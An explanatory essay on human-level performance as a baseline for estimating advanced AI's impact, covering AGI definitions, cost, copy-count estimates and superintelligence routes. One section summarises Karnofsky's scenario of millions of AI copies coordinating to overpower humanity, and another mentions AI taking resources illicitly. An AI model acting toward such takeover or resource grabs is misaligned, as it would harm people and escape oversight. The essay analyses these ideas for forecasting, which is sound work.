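# Human-level performance as a baseline for estimating the impact of advanced AI

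## What "human-level" means and what a baseline is used for

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does every cognitive task at least as well as a person. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has several competing definitions but commonly refers to AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. People estimating how advanced AI will affect the economy, science or security very often start from one of these two concepts. They suppose that a machine can do the thinking people do, then work out what would follow.

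Analysts use human ability as a baseline, a known quantity to reason from, mostly for practical reasons. Finance ministries and defence departments have to plan for a technology that does not exist yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AGI has no precedent, so historical analogies help little. Human ability is the only general intelligence whose effects anybody has seen. An analyst can find out what a chemist costs, what a team of fifty chemists produces in a year, and what happens to an industry when many trained people move into it. The analyst can then change one thing, such as the number of chemists or their hourly price, and work out the result.

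*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a 2026 article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that societies have only ever progressed as fast as humans could produce and apply new ideas. Ploughs and steam engines transformed the world partly by supporting more people and letting each of them do more. It concludes that machines that replace the labour itself could bring changes at least as deep as industrialisation. Every step of this argument relies on what human workers have done, so it matters a good deal which workers are meant, what work they do and how much they are paid.

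### Which people, which tasks, what cost

People vary widely in how well they do any given task, which the essay *Keep the Future Human* lists first among the problems with "human level". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. In practice, writers choose a reference person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual, and explicitly not the pooled knowledge of all such individuals. Another option is the best person in each field, but a machine that met that standard in every field would be more capable than any person who has ever lived.

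A "median human" baseline depends on which people are counted. For reading chest X-rays, the median could be an adult who cannot do it at all or, if only people who do it for a living are counted, a competent radiologist. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced the "Levels of AGI" in *Position*, compare AI with adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing English they count only fluent, literate English speakers. Genewein and colleagues equate their "median human" with a level on that scale, so presumably they mean skilled adults too. A reader who takes the term to mean the median of all adults will picture a much weaker machine than they probably intend.

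A human baseline also depends on when the people lived and what tools they had, because better technology makes people more capable. Genewein and colleagues therefore measure AGI against the people of today. For superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people or large organisations of people at most cognitive work, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Without some limit like this, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them.

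Definitions of human-level AI also differ in which tasks they cover. The broadest cover everything people do, including manual work. Narrower ones cover all cognitive work, work a remote employee can do through a computer, or work somebody will pay for. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares three companies' wordings. Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as matching people at all tasks. Google's wording requires AI to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Leaked documents reportedly show that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI.

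These may look like quibbles over drafting, but they move forecasts a long way. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, in the same survey. Differences in how the survey framed a question could shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years with the definition held fixed. (Language models drafted most of the prose of that report, as its authors disclose, but the figures come from a published survey.)

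People often overlook cost when they talk about human-level AI. In a short post, *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, distinguished a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost from one that does so at the price of a human. She argued that the first could plausibly arrive years before the second and should be much less exciting economically, yet people often imagine the two arriving together because they have no separate words for them.

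AI Impacts (2014) asks whether a system that reproduces a person for ten billion dollars a year would count as human-level. If the first such system costs that much and the professional it replaces costs $100,000 a year, its cost must fall by a factor of 100,000 to match the professional's. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gives about 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed job by a factor of about three each year. Together, these gains make the job at least four times cheaper each year. At a factor of four, the system would match the professional's cost in a little over eight years. If it started at only ten times the professional's cost, it would take about twenty months.

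Neither number is a forecast. Since 2023, the market price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster than fourfold a year, by a factor of roughly five to thirteen, which would shorten the delay. However, an early system might also be slow, and AI Impacts thinks this makes the delay hard to infer from prices alone. Still, a delay of between months and most of a decade is enough to make an estimate that ignores it unreliable.

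The meaning an analyst needs depends on the question. AI Impacts uses "human-level at human cost" for questions about jobs and economic growth, because employers will not replace a $100,000 worker with a $10 billion machine. It uses "at any cost" for questions such as how the public will react or whether such a system would take resources illicitly, since one very expensive machine could be enough for either to happen.

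### Three definitions and one imagined machine

Three definitions in current use differ on these points. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Morris and colleagues propose a scale instead of a single threshold. A general system is Emerging if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, Competent if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th, Exceptional at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. It must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, to be rated at that level. It doesn't have to perform physical tasks or be deployed, so a system that could do the work qualifies even if the law or public opinion keeps it out of use. They consider Competent AGI the best match for many existing definitions, but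 place OpenAI's threshold at Exceptional.

80,000 Hours defines human-level AI as AI that can "compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks", or at least on "the most economically valuable ones", such as advanced research, product design and running a business.

A machine could work unsupervised and equal the top one per cent of research chemists, engineers and company directors, yet be poor at nearly everything else. It might teach children badly, mishandle upset customers, and take weeks to learn an unfamiliar office routine. This machine is AGI by the 80,000 Hours wording, because it competes on the most valuable tasks. On the Levels scale it is not even Competent, because it falls below the median on most tasks. It also fails OpenAI's definition if "most economically valuable work" has its natural meaning, the greater part of all the work that people pay for. It would pass if the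 phrase were "the most economically valuable work", meaning the work with the highest value. A baseline estimate of this machine's impact could be very large, because it might produce a great deal of new chemistry, even if classrooms and call centres hardly changed.

The same thing happened with a real system when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which Franzen (2026) quoted alongside the charter's definition in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI's launch materials make no such formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* noted that days earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of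 Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came years ago with the first large language models, because they were already general even if they were not very good. Morris and colleagues had answered that argument in 2023, saying that a system that can attempt anything but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough to count. Anyone who hears that AGI has arrived should therefore check that the claim uses the same definition as an estimate of AGI's impact before relying on that estimate.

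### Three claims about the baseline

Suppose everyone settles on a definition. People still use it to say three different things, and often slide between them without noticing.

The lower-bound claim is that human-level AI is sufficient to produce effects of at least a stated size. 80,000 Hours holds a version of this claim, that AI matching people at the tasks that most drive innovation and production is "likely enough" to set off very rapid progress. The word "likely" makes this a probable lower bound rather than a guaranteed one.

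The threshold claim is that AI must reach human level before it can have effects of that size. People seldom seem to argue for this explicitly, but they assume it when they treat the forecast date of AGI as the date on which AI starts to matter. 80,000 Hours rejects the claim because a narrow system that excels at biotechnology or cyberattacks could do serious harm without being able to run a business. OpenAI also expected "broad societal impact before AGI" when it wrote its charter. Some researchers avoid the problem by talking about transformative AI, which they define by the size of its effect on society, whether or not it matches human performance.

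The stand-in claim is that analysts can estimate the effects of AI by treating AI systems as additional people. They usually count each copy, meaning one running instance of a trained model, as one worker. For example, 80,000 Hours suggests that thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI engineer might run at once.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, copies might add as much as the same number of employees would, but the world might be able to afford only a hundred thousand of them. A head count would then correctly predict no large effect, because the workforce numbers in the billions, and the lower-bound claim would be false. If a narrow tool had already caused a catastrophe by then, the threshold claim would be false too.

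Or the threshold claim might be true, so that nothing short of human level changes much, but the first human-level system costs ten billion dollars a year and never gets cheaper. Again, no large effect follows. The head count is also misleading if all the copies share a blind spot, because the thousandth copy then adds less than a thousandth colleague would. The lower-bound claim can also be true on its own. Large effects might reliably follow human level, while narrower systems cause other large effects earlier and the copies pool what they learn so thoroughly that counting them as separate workers doesn't predict the result.

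Different objections to the baseline challenge different claims. The view that human-level systems would do far more than the same number of people contradicts the stand-in claim but is consistent with the lower bound. Evidence that weaker systems have large effects counts only against the threshold claim. AI Impacts gives the example of a machine that cuts hair slightly worse than any hairdresser but so cheaply that it replaces them all. Slow adoption and physical or legal bottlenecks (steps that nobody can speed up and that hold back the whole process) could undermine the lower bound. They don't necessarily undermine the stand-in claim, because a million extra human researchers would also have to wait for the same laboratories. The objection that "human level" is not one measurable quantity applies to all three claims, because they all use the phrase.

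A stricter definition of "human-level" makes the lower-bound claim more plausible and the threshold claim less so. If the term means matching the best expert in every field for less than a human wage, the lower-bound claim is easy to believe, but the threshold claim is very hard to believe because a machine that fell just short would already change a great deal. If it means matching the median adult on most tasks at any price, the lower-bound claim is the doubtful one. An analyst who takes the size of the effects from the strict definition and the date of arrival from the loose one can go badly wrong.

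### Differences in degree and in kind

The stand-in claim depends on how far AI systems differ from the people they stand in for. A difference in degree means that the system does what people do, only faster, more cheaply or more accurately. For example, Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, which let him get more done. An analyst using a human baseline can easily account for this difference by counting a system as five people if it works five times as fast as one.

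A difference in kind means either something that no number of people could do or a failure that no competent person makes. Copying is an example of the first. Genewein and colleagues point out that one can copy an AI system together with all its accumulated experience. No number of doctors could transfer one doctor's twenty years of practice to ten thousand others. The protein-structure program AlphaFold is a less certain case. 80,000 Hours says that human minds are fundamentally unable to do what it does, which is true of unaided minds looking at a list of molecules. But laboratories were slowly working out protein structures by experiment long before AlphaFold, so measured by the result, the difference looks more like one of degree.

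As an example of failure, Morris and colleagues mention the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew better than most people can but sometimes gave a hand the wrong number of fingers. A weak illustrator draws an ugly hand with the right number of fingers. An analyst who counted DALL-E 2 as a number of extra illustrators would estimate the number of pictures about right but would have no reason to budget for someone to check the fingers.

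## The case for human level as a lower bound

People who defend human level as a lower bound assume, conservatively, that an advanced AI system has no ability that people lack. It plans about as well as a capable professional, has good ideas about as often, and is no more persuasive. They add only that the system is software, so its owner can run as many copies as their computers will hold. They argue that even such a system would have very large effects, and that one better than people at some things would have larger effects still.

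### How the argument developed

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of the argument in the mid-2010s, when he thought human-level AI had more than a one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime. He predicted that economic growth would speed up at least tenfold, that wages would fall very far, and that human wishes would stop being the only goal-directed force shaping the future.

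None of this requires machines smarter than people. Today the workforce grows only as fast as people have and raise children, while a workforce of machines could grow as fast as machines can build more machines. Christiano also considered what happens when machines do the research that makes machines cheaper. Suppose a year of human research halves their cost. The same amount of machine research should halve it again, but the same budget now buys twice as much research, so this halving takes six months and the next takes three. He thought progress was very unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, because returns to research diminish, but he still expected a period of very fast progress. He pointed out that growth had sped up before. Around ten thousand years ago, the world economy took more than 1,500 years to double. This fell to about 150 years in the 17th century and about 15 in the 20th.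 He didn't consider the trend a reliable forecast, but thought it showed that much faster growth shouldn't surprise anyone.

Christiano's machines did physical work as well as thinking, and he didn't estimate how many there would be. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, left out the physical work and estimated how many AI systems there could be. He argued that "merely human-level" AI could overpower humanity by rivalling it in population and resources. Others who feared that outcome had imagined a superintelligence with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". Karnofsky set aside why AI systems would try, and assumed that they coordinated against people. He compared them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation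 using only the internet. If that would worry us, he argued, so should a large population of AI systems without bodies.

80,000 Hours published its current version of the argument in February 2026. It assumes still less, because it only requires AI to match people at the most valuable cognitive work. One of its examples is the cash machine. Bank tellers kept their jobs after it was introduced because they had other tasks to move into. If a machine could also manage the bank's computer systems, contribute to its strategy and advise its customers, for less than the staff cost, tellers would have much less other work to move into.

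The writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects to this example, arguing that people would keep some jobs even if AI were better at everything. AI systems would specialise where their advantage was greatest, leaving people to work where their own disadvantage was smallest. 80,000 Hours replies that AI labour might not be scarce enough for this to matter, because companies could run so many copies of an AI system. The strength of that reply depends on how many copies they could run.

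### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky took his figures from "biological anchors", a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing it would take to train and run AI with very large effects on society. He imagined a single system, arriving around 2036, that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumed that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations (a one followed by thirty zeros) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.

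The developer still has its computers when training ends. If it spends the same amount of computing again on running the finished system, it gets

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.

A year is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the developer could run one copy for roughly 300 million years or, more usefully, 300 million copies for one year each.

Karnofsky compared the 300 million copies with the world's working-age population, which he put at about five billion (65% of 7.9 billion people). The copies would equal 6% of that population, more than a thousand times Google's staff at the time, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. He called this number a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

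Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

| Change | Copies running for a year | Share of 5 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| None (Karnofsky's inputs) | 300 million | 6% |
| Training takes 10²⁹ operations | 30 million | 0.6% |
| Training takes 10³¹ operations | 3 billion | 60% |
| Each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second | 30 million | 0.6% |
| Each copy needs 10¹³ operations a second | 3 billion | 60% |
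| The developer gives copies a tenth of the computing | 30 million | 0.6% |
| Each copy works day and night and counts as 4.2 people on a 40-hour week | 300 million, equal to about 1.3 billion workers | 25% |

How fast each copy of an AI works makes little difference to the total amount of work. If a copy thinks ten times as fast but needs ten times as much computing power, the developer can run only a tenth as many copies and gets the same amount done.

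The result of the division depends equally on the two computing figures, and Karnofsky's choice of either could be disputed. Cotra's central estimate for running a copy is 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times his figure. But he chose a training figure towards the low end of her range, to fit an early arrival date. He notes that her central assumptions for both would give a larger population, but at a later date.

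However, the inputs change together, because a bigger model takes more computing both to train and to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) uses the rule of thumb that the computing needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computing used to train it. By this rule, a system that took 10²⁸ operations to train, a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, would need a tenth as much computing to run, and the computing used to train it could run 30 million copies for a year. For a system trained with 10²⁶ operations, the number would be three million.

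So the result depends heavily on the size of the training run. If a system takes less computing to train, somebody can afford to build it sooner, but the computing used to train it will run fewer copies. This is a difficulty for anyone who expects human-level AI to arrive both very soon and in vast numbers. If training took very little computing, though, a large developer would own far more than it had used, and the training run would no longer be a useful guide to the number of copies. It would then be better to start from the chips that developers have.

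### Counting from existing chips

The research organisation Epoch AI did this in October 2025, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia) for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word). That gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

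The harder step is deciding how many tokens make up one person's working day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing the daily token total by that gives 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI made a second estimate using software tasks on which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had timed people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated a median of seven million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced seven million employees.

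Epoch AI's median is about a fortieth of Karnofsky's figure, though the two mostly agree on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had 10²⁵ operations a day for running models. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations a second, that would run about 1.2 million copies around the clock, which would match 3.5 million people working eight-hour days, or half of Epoch AI's median. The estimates differ mainly because Karnofsky's developer has more computing. It spreads 10³⁰ operations over a year, which is about 270 times as much per day as Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI.

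OpenAI's spending on computing roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. If spending kept doubling every year, and each dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, OpenAI would close that gap in about five years. Epoch AI cautions that this growth might slow.

Other ways of counting give lower numbers. If running a worker takes as much computing as a human brain, which Epoch AI puts at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same chips support only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI says this is 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures imply about 70 times.) 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, gives 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026, nearly the same number Epoch AI gave for one company. It assumes each worker produces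 57.6 million tokens a month, about twelve times Epoch AI's figure for human thought. One of its methods starts from what customers pay AI providers, so that method measures the work people are buying now, which may be much less than the chips could do.

The largest estimates, like Karnofsky's, describe a future developer that has just finished training a model. 80,000 Hours reports that Tom Davidson, who researches the economic effects of advanced AI, has suggested 100 million copies of a system that could fully replace a human AI engineer. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper expect that a lab whose AI can replace all its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. A lab of one to three thousand people would then have a workforce of 100 to 300 million. This is close to Karnofsky's number but isn't strong independent support for it, because Cotra also wrote the report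 he used.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that a developer could use its training computers to run "millions of instances" at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the size of the computer clusters projected for about 2027. Each million instances would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people working the same hours, so his estimate overlaps with the others once speed is included. However, he assumes systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so his case is much less cautious than one that assumes only human-level ability.

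80,000 Hours says the estimates differ partly because the imagined workers differ in ability. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, has a few thousand copies of the first unreliable coding agent and hundreds of thousands of the first superhuman one. A company has little reason to run a hundred million copies of an agent that keeps making mistakes, even if it has enough chips.

Whether seven million workers is a lot depends on where they work. Epoch AI points out that the world's workforce is at least a hundred times larger, so seven million would be too few to cause explosive growth even if each could fully replace a person. Human-level AI running on the chips of late 2025 would therefore not have transformed the world economy straight away. But the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers, and seven million AI researchers would outnumber them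 700 to one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise predicts that, soon after AI can automate AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The lower bound is therefore much easier to defend for AI research than for the whole economy, provided that adding automated researchers produces more research.

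### Why extra ability should not shrink the effect

Real AI systems will probably be better than people at many things, so the defenders must explain why an estimate based on exactly human abilities is still useful. They argue that the owner of a more capable system could still use it to do a person's job, so leaving out its further abilities can only make the estimate too low. Epoch AI similarly calls its head count a lower bound on economic impact because AI will also do things that no human could, and says the bound becomes more meaningful as AI learns to do more human tasks.

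The argument for a lower bound is good if everything else stays the same, but greater ability could change other things. A more capable model might need more computing power, so the same chips would run fewer copies. A government might allow an AI with an ordinary chemist's skills into every laboratory but restrict access to one with far greater skills. The argument also concerns how much AI can do, which isn't the same as how much net harm or benefit results. If AI became much better than people at finding and fixing software flaws before attackers could use them, the extra ability would reduce the damage below the level predicted from a human baseline.

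The head count also assumes that people could do the work remotely. A remote employee can design a drug, but someone has to test it in a laboratory. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI could still speed up physical work indirectly, for example by designing more efficient production processes, or because people would move into manual jobs as AI took over other jobs. It treats this as an open question.

Another assumption is that enough chips are free to run the copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a developer would not switch its training computers to running copies, because the developer would then have nothing to train the next model on. The magazine guesses that a lab would use roughly 60% of its computing to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. If the copies in Karnofsky's scenario got only the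 experimental share, there would be 30 million of them.

But most of the computing that serves customers would also be running copies, and the work they did for customers would still count towards the effect on the economy, even if the lab couldn't use them for its own research. The objection is stronger for AI research, because researchers need computing for experiments and every copy that a lab runs leaves less for them. Inference Magazine concludes that if the copies' ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the lab should run none. That would be a serious problem for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but it doesn't apply to copies that draft contracts or design bridges.

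### The cost of running copies

The argument also depends on copies being cheap to run. Karnofsky's calculation assumes, following Cotra's report, that AI costs far more to train than to run. The prices of existing models are the best evidence on running costs.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on whole tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and records of how many tokens each model used. This is a better measure than the price per token, because newer models often "reason" at length before answering and so use many more tokens. The researchers estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year among models that offered the best performance for their price. The software estimate is much less certain than the science one, because it uses only 21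 price observations, compared with 138 for science.

The rate of decline varied widely around the average. On the science test, the price of the highest level of performance fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell 1.7-fold. When the researchers included models that weren't the best value, prices fell only about half as fast.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers built larger models that reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on the science test coincided with higher spending. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of abstract puzzles. So the first system to reach human level may well be expensive to run.

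The price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling, which suggests that human-level AI wouldn't stay expensive for long. Epoch AI estimated that a task that takes a software engineer an hour would cost $50 to $100 if the engineer did it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 did. Suppose the first human-level system costs a hundred times as much as GPT-5, or $100 to $1,000 for the same amount of work. At $1,000, it would cost twenty times as much as an engineer paid $50. If its price then fell five- to tenfold a year, it would match the engineer's in 16 to 22 months. This assumes that the price of doing whole jobs falls as fast as the price of answering test questions. It may not, since a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a test can still be worse at the job.

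The price trend also exaggerates how quickly the number of copies would grow. Prices fall partly because competition reduces providers' profits and partly because chips improve, and neither lets anyone run more copies on the chips they already have. Gundlach and colleagues isolated the effect of better software by looking at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little room for a markup, and then removing the effect of cheaper hardware. They estimated that better software alone lowers prices by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, with no new chips, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become five billion in about two and a half years, and Epoch AI's seven million would reach the same number in six years.

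Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers and finds that published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. This rate is the largest source of uncertainty in his model of whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration.

Lower running costs may not free up chips for new AI workers either. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, but argues that each drop attracts so much new use that total energy consumption still rises. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects computing to become more expensive as AI improves. If one chip could run a human-level software engineer, he argues, its owner could charge rent in line with an engineer's pay. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,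 relays this argument in his newsletter.

If Patel is right, low running costs might not mean low prices for employers, at least while chips are scarce. Companies would use copies for the best-paid work first, and an office that employs clerks might not be able to afford them. But higher rent for chips wouldn't reduce the number of chips or copies they could run, and it would give manufacturers a strong reason to make more chips. Patel's argument is therefore a better objection to rapid change in ordinary jobs than to large effects in software or research.

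### Objections to the 2036 scenario

In a detailed critique of Karnofsky's scenario, a self-described non-specialist questions whether anyone could afford it. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. The critic notes that the price of computing seems to halve every two and a half to four years, which would reduce the cost to between $160 billion and $740 billion by 2036. But Cotra had assumed that spending on a training run would reach at most about $100 billion, and not until 2040. Karnofsky notes that his training figure is about ten times the central estimate of what would be available in 2036.

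The best reply is that human-level AI may not need such a large training run. By the square-root rule, a training run a hundred times smaller would still use enough compute to operate 30 million copies for a year. That is a tenth of the 300 million, but still several thousand times the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

The critic also thinks Karnofsky neglects international politics. The United States and China might each see the other's lead in AI as a threat to its existence, and the country that developed human-level AI first might have only six months to two years before its rival caught up. It would probably use its copies more for weapons, surveillance and securing raw materials than for general science. This is a plausible criticism of Karnofsky's story, but it does little to weaken the lower bound. An arms race staffed by millions of AI workers would be a very large effect,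 and a second country with its own copies would add to it.

The most practical objection is that so many workers would be hard to manage. The critic imagines a manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly receives a million new staff. Somebody has to write their job descriptions, decide who reports to whom, and stop them from duplicating each other's work. The critic suggests some partial solutions. Research might divide easily into separate projects, more capable copies could supervise the others, and companies might have years of practice with weaker systems first. The critic finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and doubts that it depends on having hundreds of millions of copies.

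These solutions would still take time, and so would turning the copies' ideas into products. Manufacturers have to build and test physical designs, and regulators have to approve many of them. The critic says drugs take ten to fifteen years to get from invention to market, while a phone app takes weeks or months to write. Karnofsky's calculation gives the amount of work the copies could do in a year, but people might wait much longer for the results, especially in medicine.

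## The case that human level understates what such systems could do

The lower-bound argument is based on a hypothetical AI system that has every human ability and no others. Critics object that nobody is likely to build such a system, because by the time a machine can do everything people can do, it will do many things far better than anyone. They argue that picturing it as an extra person is therefore misleading.

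### Skills that improve at different rates

Grace made this argument in the post where she separated human level at any cost from human level at human cost. She pointed out that an AI system's skills may develop at different rates. A machine with the full set of human skills in 2015, when she was writing, would have been much better than people at arithmetic. She thought "human-level" was misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with people as an equal. A machine at least as good as a person at everything would be what people usually think of as extremely superhuman. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, even though they only require it to match the median person.

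An invented example shows how far human level could understate a system's abilities. Suppose an AI system has ten skills, its level in each doubles every year, and the skills reach human level one at a time, a year apart. When the tenth skill reaches human level, the first has had nine more years to grow and is at 2⁹, or 512 times, human level. The second is at 256 times, the third at 128, and so on. When the system first matches people at all ten skills, its average level is therefore about 102 times human level.

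The problem remains under a looser definition of AGI. If a system only has to match people in a majority of the ten skills, it qualifies four years earlier, when the sixth skill reaches human level. At that point its best skill is at 32 times human level and its worst is at one sixteenth of human level.

More generally, if the first skill reaches human level *g* years before the last and doubles every *d* years, it ends up at 2^(*g*/*d*) times human level. The conclusion therefore depends on how many doublings fit between the first crossing and the last. If all ten skills crossed within nine months, the first would finish at less than twice human level, and the system would be roughly like an extra person. If they crossed over nine years but took three years to double, the first would finish at eight times human level. Some skills also have a ceiling, such as spelling, where a system that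 never makes a mistake can't become more accurate.

People also already use machines for much of what machines do best. An accountant with a spreadsheet effectively has superhuman arithmetic, so an AI accountant's arithmetic adds very little. Grace's argument is stronger for skills that no cheap tool provides, or that become more useful when one system combines them. For example, today's language models can take in several books in seconds. That ability would be much more useful in a system that could also find where two of the books disagree and design an experiment to settle the disagreement.

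### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises three ways he described that a mind could be far more capable than a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and adding more of them or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, even if it is no better or faster than they are at ordinary tasks.

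Analysts who count human-like workers can represent the collective form fairly well, because it is already made up of workers. But they may wrongly assume that those workers would be organised as people are. Large companies need layers of managers partly because each person can only talk to a few others at a time. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive might, almost literally, talk to every employee. A million copies organised this way could achieve more than a company of a million people.

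A head count can represent speed only when the work divides easily. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Suppose a project takes one person a year and half of it has to happen in a fixed order. Ten people would need six months for that half and about 18 days for the rest. One worker ten times as fast would finish the whole project in about five weeks. An analyst who counted the fast worker as ten ordinary ones would therefore estimate a finishing date more than five months too late, despite having the right amount of work.

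AI systems could eventually think far faster than people. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches to match one firing of a neuron, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person and get through a year of human thinking in under an hour. This argument is about what the hardware might permit, and is poor evidence about the speed of any particular system. Amodei's estimate for the near future is far lower, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

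A count of equivalent human workers can't represent the quality of an AI's work. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could plausibly do work as far beyond people as calculus is beyond chimpanzees. Even a million people might be unable to do that work, just as a million chimpanzees can't do calculus.

One objection is that an advantage in quality may just be an advantage in speed. A commenter in the discussion thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* points out that a person can, very slowly, follow the steps of any computation a machine can carry out. This is true in principle but irrelevant in practice. Karnofsky assumed that a human-level system would perform 10¹⁴ operations a second. Someone doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would need about three million years to reproduce one second of its work.

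Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a large enough workforce of human-level systems might design a quality superintelligence. An estimate based on human workers could then be accurate when the first human-level systems arrived but badly out of date soon afterwards.

### From human level to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues investigate how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They treat intelligence as a continuous scale, based on a measure called the Legg–Hutter score:

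score = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is a system's expected performance on a task, *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, and the sum runs over every task that a computer could in principle simulate. Simple tasks therefore count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide. Still, human ability is not part of the formula. It is one of many points on the scale, and the theory gives no reason for progress to stop there.

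They set a much higher standard for superintelligence, which should outperform tens of thousands of experts and do the same work perhaps ten times faster. A system that only matched human experts at a broad range of tasks would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep adding computing power and data and building bigger models. They could find a fundamentally different way to build AI, which Genewein and colleagues consider almost impossible to forecast. Groups of AGI systems could become superintelligent together, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its staff could solve alone. And AI systems could help improve AI, by writing better code, by producing tools and data for later systems, or by specialising and spending the resources they save on more specialists. Developers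 could follow all four routes at once, and progress on one might speed up the others.

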